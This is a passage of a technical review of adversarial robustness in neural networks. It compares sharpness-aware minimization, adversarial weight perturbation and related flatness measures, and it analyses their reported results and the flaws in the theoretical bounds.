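| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95.5% | 48.1% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, L∞, 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| AWP, L∞, 8/255 | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial training, L2, 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| AWP, L2, 128/255 | 89.7% | 86.3% |

SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ raised robust accuracy by 20 points over stochastic gradient descent and kept clean accuracy about the same. L∞ adversarial training raised robust accuracy by another 28 points, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower. AWP, which perturbs both the inputs and the weights, was slightly more robust than adversarial training under both norms. Its clean accuracy was well below SAM's, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training on adversarial examples instead of clean images.

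SAM's gain probably does not come from gradient masking. The $\rho = 0.4$ network had 58.6% accuracy against ten-step PGD with the same L2 budget, and its accuracy was 6.8 points lower against AutoAttack. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent had a larger drop of 9.8 points. If SAM had merely made gradients less useful to PGD, AutoAttack should have removed more of the gain.

The table also shows how easily other training choices affect accuracy at this budget. Adam is a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Replacing it with plain stochastic gradient descent raised robust accuracy by 18 points, almost as much as SAM did. The paper's opening example, from CIFAR-100, compares 25.4% for SAM with 3.4% for Adam, but stochastic gradient descent was a stronger baseline at 11.4%.

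SAM helped less on other architectures. A WideResNet-28-10 improved from 39.6% to 42.0%, and a small vision transformer from 21.3% to 24.2%. These runs seem to have used $\rho = 0.1$, so a larger value might have worked better. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. L2 adversarial training reached 32.8% there, but its clean accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 57.9% for SAM.

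The effect also appeared in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image and the score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained on two segmentation datasets, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 1/255. On Stanford Background, SAM raised the score under attack from 57.3 to 58.7, close to the 59.0 of adversarial training at 1/255, and scored about five points higher than adversarial training on clean images. On VOC2012, the best SAM network scored 40.4 under attack, compared with 37.7 for ordinary training and 56.9 for the best adversarially trained network.

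They also fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, then attacked it by replacing words in the reviews. SAM reduced one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%. Adding reviews altered by the first attack to the training data reduced that attack's success rate to 16.9%, but the second attack then succeeded slightly more often than it did against the ordinary model.

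The paper reports two different accuracies under AutoAttack for SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower figure is probably correct, because the same network had 53.5% accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

The results on corrupted images, where SAM appears to do much better than adversarial training, are harder to believe. The L∞ adversarially trained network scores 84.5% on clean images but only 16.1% on images with altered brightness, where guessing would score 10%. An evaluation error seems more likely than a real drop of that size, so these results are weak evidence about either method.

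### The size of the attacks

An L2 budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10. If an attacker spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by just over half a colour level. An L∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, about 14 times as large. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), which studies adversarial training across several computers, describes even an L2 budget of 128/255 as relatively mild.

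Zhang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at an L∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the standard one. The accuracy of the $\rho = 0.4$ network fell from 94.7% on clean images to 56.4% under this attack. Since it lost 38 points when each value could move by only one colour level, it would probably have little or no accuracy left at the standard 8/255, but the paper doesn't report that test.

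An independent AutoAttack evaluation at 8/255 would show whether any of SAM's benefit remains. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) also found that SAM improves robustness, but all three authors later worked on the larger study, so it isn't an independent replication.

The weak test also makes adversarial training seem to reduce clean accuracy more than it needs to. Training with a budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy in exchange for resistance to attacks far stronger than those in the test. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues also ran adversarial training with much smaller budgets.

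| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stochastic gradient descent | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, L2, 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, L∞, 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞, 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 16/255 gave higher accuracy than a budget of 8/255 on both clean and attacked images. At 16/255, clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with SAM at $\rho = 0.5$, but robust accuracy was almost 28 points higher. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.9 points.

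Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. That is reasonable if losing even two or three points of clean accuracy is unacceptable, or if there isn't enough compute for multi-step PGD training. Anyone who wants protection against weak attacks would do better with adversarial training at a small perturbation budget.

### A measure of sharpness that depends on confidence

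Walter and colleagues started from flatness instead. They split a network into its last layer, with weights $W$, and everything before it, which turns an image into a list of features $h$. For an image to which the network assigns class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, their measure of sharpness is

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2 \; \sum_{j=1}^k p_j(1-p_j) \; \|h\|^2.$$

The sum and the last factor come from the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, whose trace with respect to the last layer's weights is exactly $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\|h\|^2$ for one image. Multiplying by $\|W\|^2$ keeps the measure the same when the layers are rescaled.

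The middle factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, and 0.0198 when one has a probability of 0.99. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so a confident mistake looks just as flat as a confident correct answer. The table shows this for an attack that gradually lowers the probability of the correct class.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Confidence factor |
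|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0198 |

The loss rises throughout, but the confidence factor rises only until the predicted label changes and then falls back to where it started.

Walter and colleagues argue that the last layer is enough to judge a whole ReLU network without attention, because all the curvature originates in the loss and the last layer. The earlier layers only pass it backwards, so if the curvature at the output is zero, it is zero in every earlier layer too.

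### What flatness guarantees near an image

To derive a guarantee, Walter and colleagues treat an attack on the image as a relative change of at most $C\|\delta\|/r$ to the last layer's weights, where $C$ limits how much the earlier layers amplify a change and $r$ is the smallest length of the features. They expand the loss around the trained weights and drop the first-order term, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. This leaves

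$$L(w, x+\delta, y) - L(w, x, y) \;\le\; \frac{C^2\|\delta\|^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; R\,\|\delta\|^3,$$

where $R$ depends on the size of the network and its amplification, but not on $\kappa$.

Lower sharpness reduces only the first term. Even with $\kappa = 0$, the bound allows the loss to rise by $R\|\delta\|^3$, so for any chosen limit on that rise, lower sharpness can extend the guaranteed radius only so far. Walter and colleagues call this "local but not global" robustness. They don't intend the bound as a practical certificate, and attacks at the usual perturbation budgets are likely to fall well outside the guaranteed radius.

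Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out a gap in the positive half of this result. Training minimises the average loss, so only the average gradient is zero at the minimum. The gradients of individual images can still be large and cancel one another, so the guarantee for each image should include the first-order term that Walter and colleagues drop.

Opazo gives a counterexample with one input feature and two classes. The training set contains the input $x = 1$ three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best possible model assigns label 1 a probability of 2/3 at this input. The average gradient is zero because the two examples with label 1 balance the one with label 0, but each individual gradient is nonzero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232. The published bound on this rise is 0.000011, which is 210 times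 too small.

The guarantee would hold for an image whose own gradient was zero, but no finite weights achieve that with the cross-entropy loss. Greater confidence in the correct label doesn't help either. With two classes, the first-order term is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and the sharpness is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Both shrink at the same rate as $p$ approaches 1, so the missing first-order term remains just as important relative to the sharpness term.

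Omitting the first-order term also matters in trained networks. Opazo shifted the last-layer features of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and the direction that raises the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the sharpness term in every case. At 0.1%, the first-order term was typically about ten times as large as the sharpness term.

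Opazo also derives a bound that does hold. For any change $d$ to the features,

$$L(h+d) - L(h) \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|d\| + \tfrac{1}{8}D^2\|d\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. In the counterexample, this allows a rise of 0.002317, barely more than the true rise of 0.002316. It was similarly tight for tiny shifts in the ResNets, but at 1% of the features' length it typically allowed 38 times the true rise.

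The sharpness $\kappa$ doesn't appear in the repaired bound. A small gradient at the image and similar weights for the different classes limit the loss. To cover attacks on the image, the bound also needs a limit on how much the earlier layers amplify a change, which flatness in the last layer doesn't provide.

Another problem with $\kappa$ is that two networks with identical predictions can have different values. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities don't change. For example, with one feature and two classes, weights of −1 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 2, but $\|W\|^2$ is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Opazo shows that subtracting the average class weight vector from each class's weights removes the discrepancy.

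### Following an attack into a flat region

Walter and colleagues also measured the sharpness of normally trained networks at every step of a PGD attack, using ten steps of size 2/255 and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. Sharpness rose until the attack crossed the boundary between two predicted labels, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The final adversarial examples therefore lay in flat regions where the network was confident and wrong, as the confidence factor predicts.

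In *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), Walter, Adilova and colleagues described the flat regions where attacks end up, and called them "uncanny valleys". They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at around the third attack step for all four. The CIFAR-100 networks were already fairly sharp at the clean images, but the attacks still ended in flat regions. A single step often stopped in a sharp region, so an evaluator who used only FGSM could easily have concluded that adversarial examples are sharp.

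Adversarial training moved the flat regions farther from the images. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 PGD steps at 12/255. Networks trained with budgets below 4/255 behaved like ordinary ones, except that sharpness peaked later in the attack. With training budgets above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout. An attack with 50 steps and a budget of 24/255 did reach flat regions in those networks. That budget is three times the usual one, so some of the images may no longer have clearly shown their original class.

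If clean images and adversarial examples differ in sharpness, a defender might be able to detect attacks by measuring it. In a preliminary test by Walter and colleagues, a single sharpness threshold distinguished the two with 92% accuracy. The test didn't include an attacker who knew about the threshold. Such an attacker could look for an adversarial example with ordinary sharpness, perhaps by stopping the attack while sharpness is still falling from its peak.

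### Making a network flatter without making it more robust

SAM changes a network in many ways at once, so Walter and colleagues isolated the effect of sharpness by multiplying the last layer's weights in trained networks by a constant. Increasing the constant leaves the predicted labels the same but makes the network more confident. The confidence factor falls exponentially, while $\|W\|^2$ grows only as the square of the constant, so $\kappa$ eventually approaches zero. If the logits of two classes differ by 4, multiplying the weights by 10 makes the difference 40 and reduces $\kappa$ by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{13}$.

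For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, multiplying the weights by 100 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 93%, the network's clean accuracy. PGD failed only because the gradients had almost vanished, and every adversarial example it had found for the original network still fooled the scaled one. Robustness hadn't changed, but an evaluator who relied on this attack would have found that flatness predicts robust accuracy very well.

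Walter and colleagues used the same scaling to study how the loss grows around an image, with a very weak L2 attack that moved 0.001 per step for 25 steps. The original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly after the attack. After scaling by 50, the loss hardly changed along most of the path, then rose suddenly. They call the flat stretch a basin, and found that images with lower sharpness in the original network had wider basins.

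A wide basin shows that the loss is stable, but not that an attacker must go farther to change the label. Scaling widens the basin without moving the decision boundary, since every image keeps its label. The correlation across images in the original network is more informative. It probably arises partly because images far from a boundary tend to get confident predictions, which have low sharpness.

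A comparison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 also suggests that a flatter network can be easier to fool. The adversarially trained network's basins were about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but the trace of its Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. The robust network was therefore slightly sharper by this measure, which Walter and colleagues attribute to its lower confidence.

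### Where the two studies agree

Both sets of experiments suggest that clean training protects a network only against very small changes. The ordinary networks kept about 90% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.025 in Walter and colleagues' weak attack, 32% at 0.125 in Zhang and colleagues' AutoAttack test, and none at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The decline is steep, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the architectures and attacks differed. SAM seems to help a network withstand slightly larger changes, and adversarial training helps it withstand much larger ones.

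The scaling experiment doesn't rule out a real gain from SAM. SAM trains a different network and can move its decision boundaries away from the images, which scaling cannot do because it never changes a predicted label. AutoAttack also includes a loss that rescaling the logits doesn't affect and an attack that uses no gradients.

The studies disagree more about the cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAM's gain to a greater reliance on robust features, although their model predicts almost no effect. Walter and colleagues' theory would attribute the gain to lower sharpness around each image, but they tested the theory by scaling weights, not by training with SAM. A more direct test would measure sharpness and the smallest successful attack for each image in networks trained with different values of $\rho$. It would have to hold confidence fixed, for instance by rescaling the logits to a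 standard size.

Both studies also concern the flatness of the clean loss. Pan found with FGSM training that a path through the weights can be flat for the training loss and still be "a cliff for robustness". In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) instead measure how the adversarial loss changes when the weights are perturbed, which requires perturbing the inputs as well.

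## Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines PGD adversarial training with a weight change like SAM's. It attacks the images, shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, and trains the network at the shifted weights. SAM flattens the clean loss, while AWP is meant to flatten the adversarial loss so that robustness on the training images carries over better to new ones.

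### Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss

To measure the flatness of the clean loss, a researcher moves the weights and computes the loss on the same images again. The adversarial loss takes more work, because the worst perturbation of each image depends on the weights. An attack computed at $w$ is out of date at $w+v$ and usually does less damage there than a fresh one. The measurement therefore has to run PGD again at every point. Along a direction $d$ in the weights, at distance $t$, the adversarial loss is

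$$g(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w+t\,d,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i).$$

Yu and colleagues (2018) and Prabhu and colleagues (2019) generated adversarial images once, on the original network, and reused them along the whole path. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which introduced AWP, argues that reusing the images severely underestimates the adversarial loss away from $w$, so a sharp loss can look flat. It says this is why neither study found a link between flatness and the robust generalisation gap.

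AWP's developers recomputed the attacks after moving the weights and found a clear link between the sharpness of the loss and the robust generalisation gap. They moved the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of the network's own weights so that rescaling the layers would not affect the result. Ten random directions gave nearly identical loss curves. In their main CIFAR-10 run, the loss became sharper as the gap widened, after about epoch 103. The same happened after about epoch 120 with a learning rate that fell smoothly, and after about epoch 175 with one that rose and then fell, so the link does not depend on one training schedule. The pattern also held for two other architectures, for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and for an L2 budget.

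They then compared plain adversarial training with early stopping, TRADES, MART and RST, a method that adds unlabelled images to the training data. The methods with flatter losses had smaller gaps. A smaller gap raises test accuracy only if training accuracy falls by less than the gap does. Early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because it ends training before the network has fitted the training images well.

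### Average and worst-case flatness

AWP's developers judged flatness from plotted curves, which can mislead. Stutz and colleagues found that training with Adam or with small batches improved robustness but made the curves look less flat. A network trained with AWP looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, can also mislead. Rescaling the weights of their baseline network changed it from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

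They proposed two numerical measures instead. Average-case flatness is the mean rise in adversarial loss under random weight changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w+v,x+\delta,y)\right] - \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w,x+\delta,y).$$

Worst-case flatness replaces the average over $v$ with a maximum. Lower values mean a flatter loss. Both measures limit the change in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of that layer's norm. Stutz and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ for random changes and only 0.00075 for the worst case, because the loss rises so quickly in the worst directions. For average-case flatness, they averaged over ten random changes. For worst-case flatness, they used PGD to search over the weights and images jointly, and kept the worst of ten attempts.

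They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many methods and settings, without early stopping. Across the networks, the adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. They caution that the worst-case measure is harder to compare across methods because it is more sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$.

The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. AutoAugment applies varied image transformations, self-supervision adds a training task that needs no labels, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

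| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Test images, early stopping | Rise in loss, average case | Rise in loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Self-supervision | 55.0% | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.33 | 2.63 |
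| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The correlations use adversarial loss rather than robust accuracy, and the loss can fall with little gain in accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that when the adversarial loss is above about 2.3, the loss from guessing among ten classes, reducing it mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers and corrects few of them. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved the average-case rise in loss but added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Some of the 0.85 correlation may therefore reflect confidence, since an overconfident network has a high loss on its mistakes, and that loss can also vary a lot when the weights change.

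### The AWP algorithm

AWP places a maximum over the weights around the objective of PGD training:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w+v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i),$$

where $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and the change to them. For each batch, the standard version works as follows:

1. Attack each image with ten PGD steps, using the current weights $w$.
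2. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss on the attacked images. In each layer, rescale the gradient to length $\gamma\|w_l\|$ to get $v_l$.
3. Keep the attacked images and compute the weight gradient again, at $w+v$.
4. Take a training step from $w+v$ with this gradient, then subtract $v$.

AWP makes adversarial training take only about 8% longer. Like SAM, it needs one extra forward and backward pass per batch. Ten-step PGD training already uses 11, so the extra one increases the number of passes by about 9%, close to the measured increase in time.

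Taking five or ten steps on the weights to find $v$ gave almost the same robust accuracy as taking one. Attacking the images again at the shifted weights and then recomputing $v$ brought small improvements but took much more computation.

### Why the two maximisations cannot be swapped

If the maximum over $v$ were inside the average, next to the maximum over $\delta_i$, each image would have its own weight change instead of sharing one.

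In the earlier two-example logistic model, an L∞ attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers both margins to 0.2, which gives an average loss of 0.598. The worst shared weight change of length 0.1 then lowers B's margin to about 0.05 but raises A's to about 0.27, and the average loss rises to 0.618. If each example had its own weight change of the same length, both margins would fall and the average loss would be 0.650.

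Swapping the maximisations therefore gives a harsher training problem that takes much more computation. The search can still alternate between images and weights, as AWP's does, because the image perturbations and the shared $v$ all raise the same average loss.

### What AWP achieved in 2020

AWP's developers first compared it with plain PGD training on a PreAct ResNet-18, using 20-step PGD as the test attack. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on test images, and "last" is the network after 200 epochs.

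| Dataset and budget | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 128/255 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, L∞, 8/255 | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| SVHN, L2, 128/255 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |

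On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 points, but early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 of them. The 2.6-point gain at the best checkpoint better measures what AWP adds. Usual remedies for overfitting, such as mixup, gave no such gain over early stopping. AWP nearly eliminated robust overfitting on the CIFAR datasets, but on SVHN with the L2 budget, robust accuracy still fell almost five points from its peak.

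Under the L∞ budget, AWP lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.57% to 82.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.33% to 54.19% on CIFAR-100. It raised clean accuracy on SVHN under the same budget, and on all three datasets under the L2 budget.

AWP also improved other forms of adversarial training. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with input perturbations of up to 8/255. The pre-trained network was first trained on another dataset.

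| Method | Robust accuracy, without AWP | Robust accuracy, with AWP | Clean accuracy, without AWP | Clean accuracy, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

These results put AWP first on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, both with and without extra data. AWP raised RST's robust accuracy by only half a point and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4 points. RST's unlabelled images also reduce the robust generalisation gap, so AWP probably had less of a gap left to reduce.

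As noted earlier for TRADES, some of the figures without AWP match published results for other teams' networks, so differences in training could account for part of the gains. A later comparison suggests that AWP itself produced most of the TRADES gain. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) report that AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES.

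### Random changes are a poor substitute

AWP's developers also tried random weight perturbation, which replaces the worst-case $v$ with noise. In an adversarially trained network, noise raised the adversarial loss noticeably only at $\gamma = 1$, where the noise had the same norm as the weights. A worst-case perturbation with $\gamma = 0.005$ raised it far more.

Much of this difference arises because only a small part of a random change to the weights lies along the gradient. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, that part is only about 0.03% of the length of the weight vector even at $\gamma = 1$, compared with 0.5% for a worst-case change at $\gamma = 0.005$. Most of the harm from random noise comes from the curvature of the loss.

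They then trained networks with noise of many sizes. Robust accuracy on test images barely changed up to $\gamma = 0.3$ and began to fall at 0.6. Noise at $\gamma = 1$ flattened the loss about as much as AWP did at 0.005, but it made the network much harder to train, so robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

In Jacobson and colleagues' experiments, training with random noise protected networks against strong weight noise better than SAM did. But those networks had to withstand random weight changes in use, while networks trained with AWP only have to withstand changed images.

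Worst-case changes can also be too large. AWP worked well for $\gamma$ between about 0.001 and 0.005. At $\gamma = 0.02$, it produced the flattest loss and the smallest gap of all the settings, but lower robust accuracy on both training and test images.

### Does flatness cause robustness to generalise?

AWP provides better evidence than a correlation does that a flatter loss causes a smaller gap, because it targets flatness directly. As $\gamma$ increased, the loss became flatter and the gap shrank. Over a moderate range of $\gamma$, robust accuracy on test images also rose.

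But AWP also stops the network from fitting the attacked training images so closely. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, it reduced robust accuracy on the training images from 89.3% to 56.9% while raising it on the test images from 37.2% to 45.7%. They argue that many successful methods avoid robust overfitting by preventing the network from fully fitting its training data. Less fitting could produce both a flatter loss and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, without the flatness causing the smaller gap.

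Comparing methods that fit the training images about equally well helps separate the two explanations. In the table of Stutz and colleagues' results, five methods have a training robust accuracy between 52% and 57%. Among these, flatness doesn't reliably predict robustness on test images. Entropy-SGD has the flattest loss in the average case but the lowest test accuracy, while AutoAugment has the sharpest loss by that measure and the second-highest test accuracy. Training on extra unlabelled images gives almost the same training accuracy and average-case flatness as AWP, but its test accuracy is 5.4 points higher. The worst-case measure doesn't rank the five in order of test accuracy either. The comparison is small and uses only 1,000 test images, but it suggests that much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between networks that overfitted and networks that didn't.

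With early stopping, AWP's lead over PGD training in the same experiments shrinks from 8.5 points to 1.0 point, or ten test images. This lead is smaller than the 2.6 points AWP's developers found under 20-step PGD, and too small to be confident about.

The largest test so far also found mixed results for flatness. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, batch size and data, and whether the model used AWP, data augmentation or early stopping. For each model, they calculated a range of measures on the training images and compared them with the robust generalisation gap under ten-step PGD.

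They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often, across all pairs of models, the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. It is 1 if this is true of every pair and −1 if it is true of none. The table gives some of their results.

| Measure on the training images | Rank correlation with the robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes sharpness, clean images | 0.05 |
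| PAC-Bayes sharpness, attacked images | 0.59 |
| Estimated sharpness, clean images | −0.07 |
| Estimated sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 |
| Average-case sharpness | −0.36 |
| Loss on attacked images | −0.78 |

Most sharpness measures correlated weakly or negatively with the gap. Where the correlation was negative, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. The exception was the PAC-Bayes measure, and only when Kim and colleagues computed it on attacked images. This partly supports the view that the flatness of the adversarial loss matters more than that of the clean loss. All the correlations varied widely between training settings, so none of the measures reliably predicts the gap.

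The loss on attacked training images correlated more strongly with the gap than any sharpness measure did. The models that fitted those images most closely had the largest gaps, as we would expect if much of AWP's effect comes from making models fit them less closely.

The negative correlations may partly result from which models the study included. Its list of settings implies that one model in seven trained only on clean images. Such models usually misclassify nearly all attacked images from both the training and test sets, so their gap is close to zero however sharp they are. One-step training can produce the same result through catastrophic overfitting.

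These results suggest that flattening the adversarial loss can help, but that flatness alone is not enough. Early stopping, strong random noise and AWP with a large $\gamma$ all produced flat losses but not the best robust accuracy. A more decisive experiment would be to train networks to the same robust accuracy on the training images while varying the flatness of their adversarial loss.

### Combining curvature with the size of the weights

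One response is that flatness works only in combination with something else. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine it with the size of the weights:

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \|W_k\|_F \sqrt{\text{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

Here $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights.

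The index comes from a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust generalisation gap. If the noise in layer $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$, the layer contributes two terms to the bound:

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \text{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. More noise lowers the first term and raises the second. The best choice of $\sigma_k^2$ makes them equal, and their sum is then $\sqrt{2/\lambda}\;\|W_k\|_F\sqrt{\text{Tr}(H_k)}$. Rescaling the layers leaves the index unchanged, because the effects on the norm and the trace cancel.

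Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and found that the index rose and fell with the gap during training. Weight size mattered most early on, and curvature mattered most after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. This is still a correlation, and almost anything that changes steadily late in training would move with the gap.

They also used the index to control training, with an algorithm that adjusts the learning rate whenever the index exceeds a threshold after epoch 100. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 46.35% to 52.98%, but the best checkpoint's robust accuracy rose only from 53.04% to 53.80%.

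Most of the final gain may have little to do with the index. A learning rate that rose and fell smoothly, without using the index, reached 50.85% in the same comparison. If the algorithm mostly lowers the learning rate, it also slows further fitting of the training images, much as early stopping does. A useful control would apply the same sequence of learning rates to a new run without using the index. Xu and Zhang also note that the traces take a lot of computation and that the index fluctuates widely for reasons they don't understand.

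### Newer methods

Jin and colleagues regularise the weights without perturbing them. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds generally assume that the random changes to different weights are independent. Jin and colleagues derive a bound that allows correlations, and they infer from it that weaker correlations should improve robust generalisation. Their method, S2O, penalises an estimate of these correlations. Storing the full Hessian for a layer of 1,000 units would take several terabytes, so they estimate the correlations from the layer's inputs and apply the penalty only to the last layer. Training takes about 20% longer.

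They tested S2O with and without AWP, using TRADES as the base method. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | TRADES | With S2O | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

AWP alone did better than S2O alone in every row. Adding S2O to AWP helped in two of the three cases. In the third, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 1.5 points but lowered it slightly under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Adding S2O raised clean accuracy in all three cases.

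Varying the strength of the S2O penalty also shows that a smaller robust generalisation gap does not always mean a more robust network. For a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training, a penalty of 0.05 reduced the gap from 9.6 to 8.2 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.5%. A penalty of 0.3 reduced the gap further, to 5.1 points, but accuracy fell to 46.5%, lower than with no penalty.

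Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, adapt AWP to CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additions to them. Their method, GRACE, restricts the worst-case weight change to a small set of directions, with more directions in layers where it estimates the loss to be more curved. An additional loss term keeps the model's features similar for clean images, attacked images and perturbed weights.

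After fine-tuning on ImageNet, GRACE had 74.21% clean accuracy and 25.44% accuracy under attack at 4/255. TeCoA, an earlier method that perturbs only the images, had 52.54% and 24.40%. However, TeCoA changed all the weights. When Chopra and colleagues gave it LoRA as well, its clean accuracy rose to 60.0%, and its combined adversarial score was 22.5, against 22.4 for GRACE. (A quarter of that score comes from naturally difficult photographs that nobody has attacked.)

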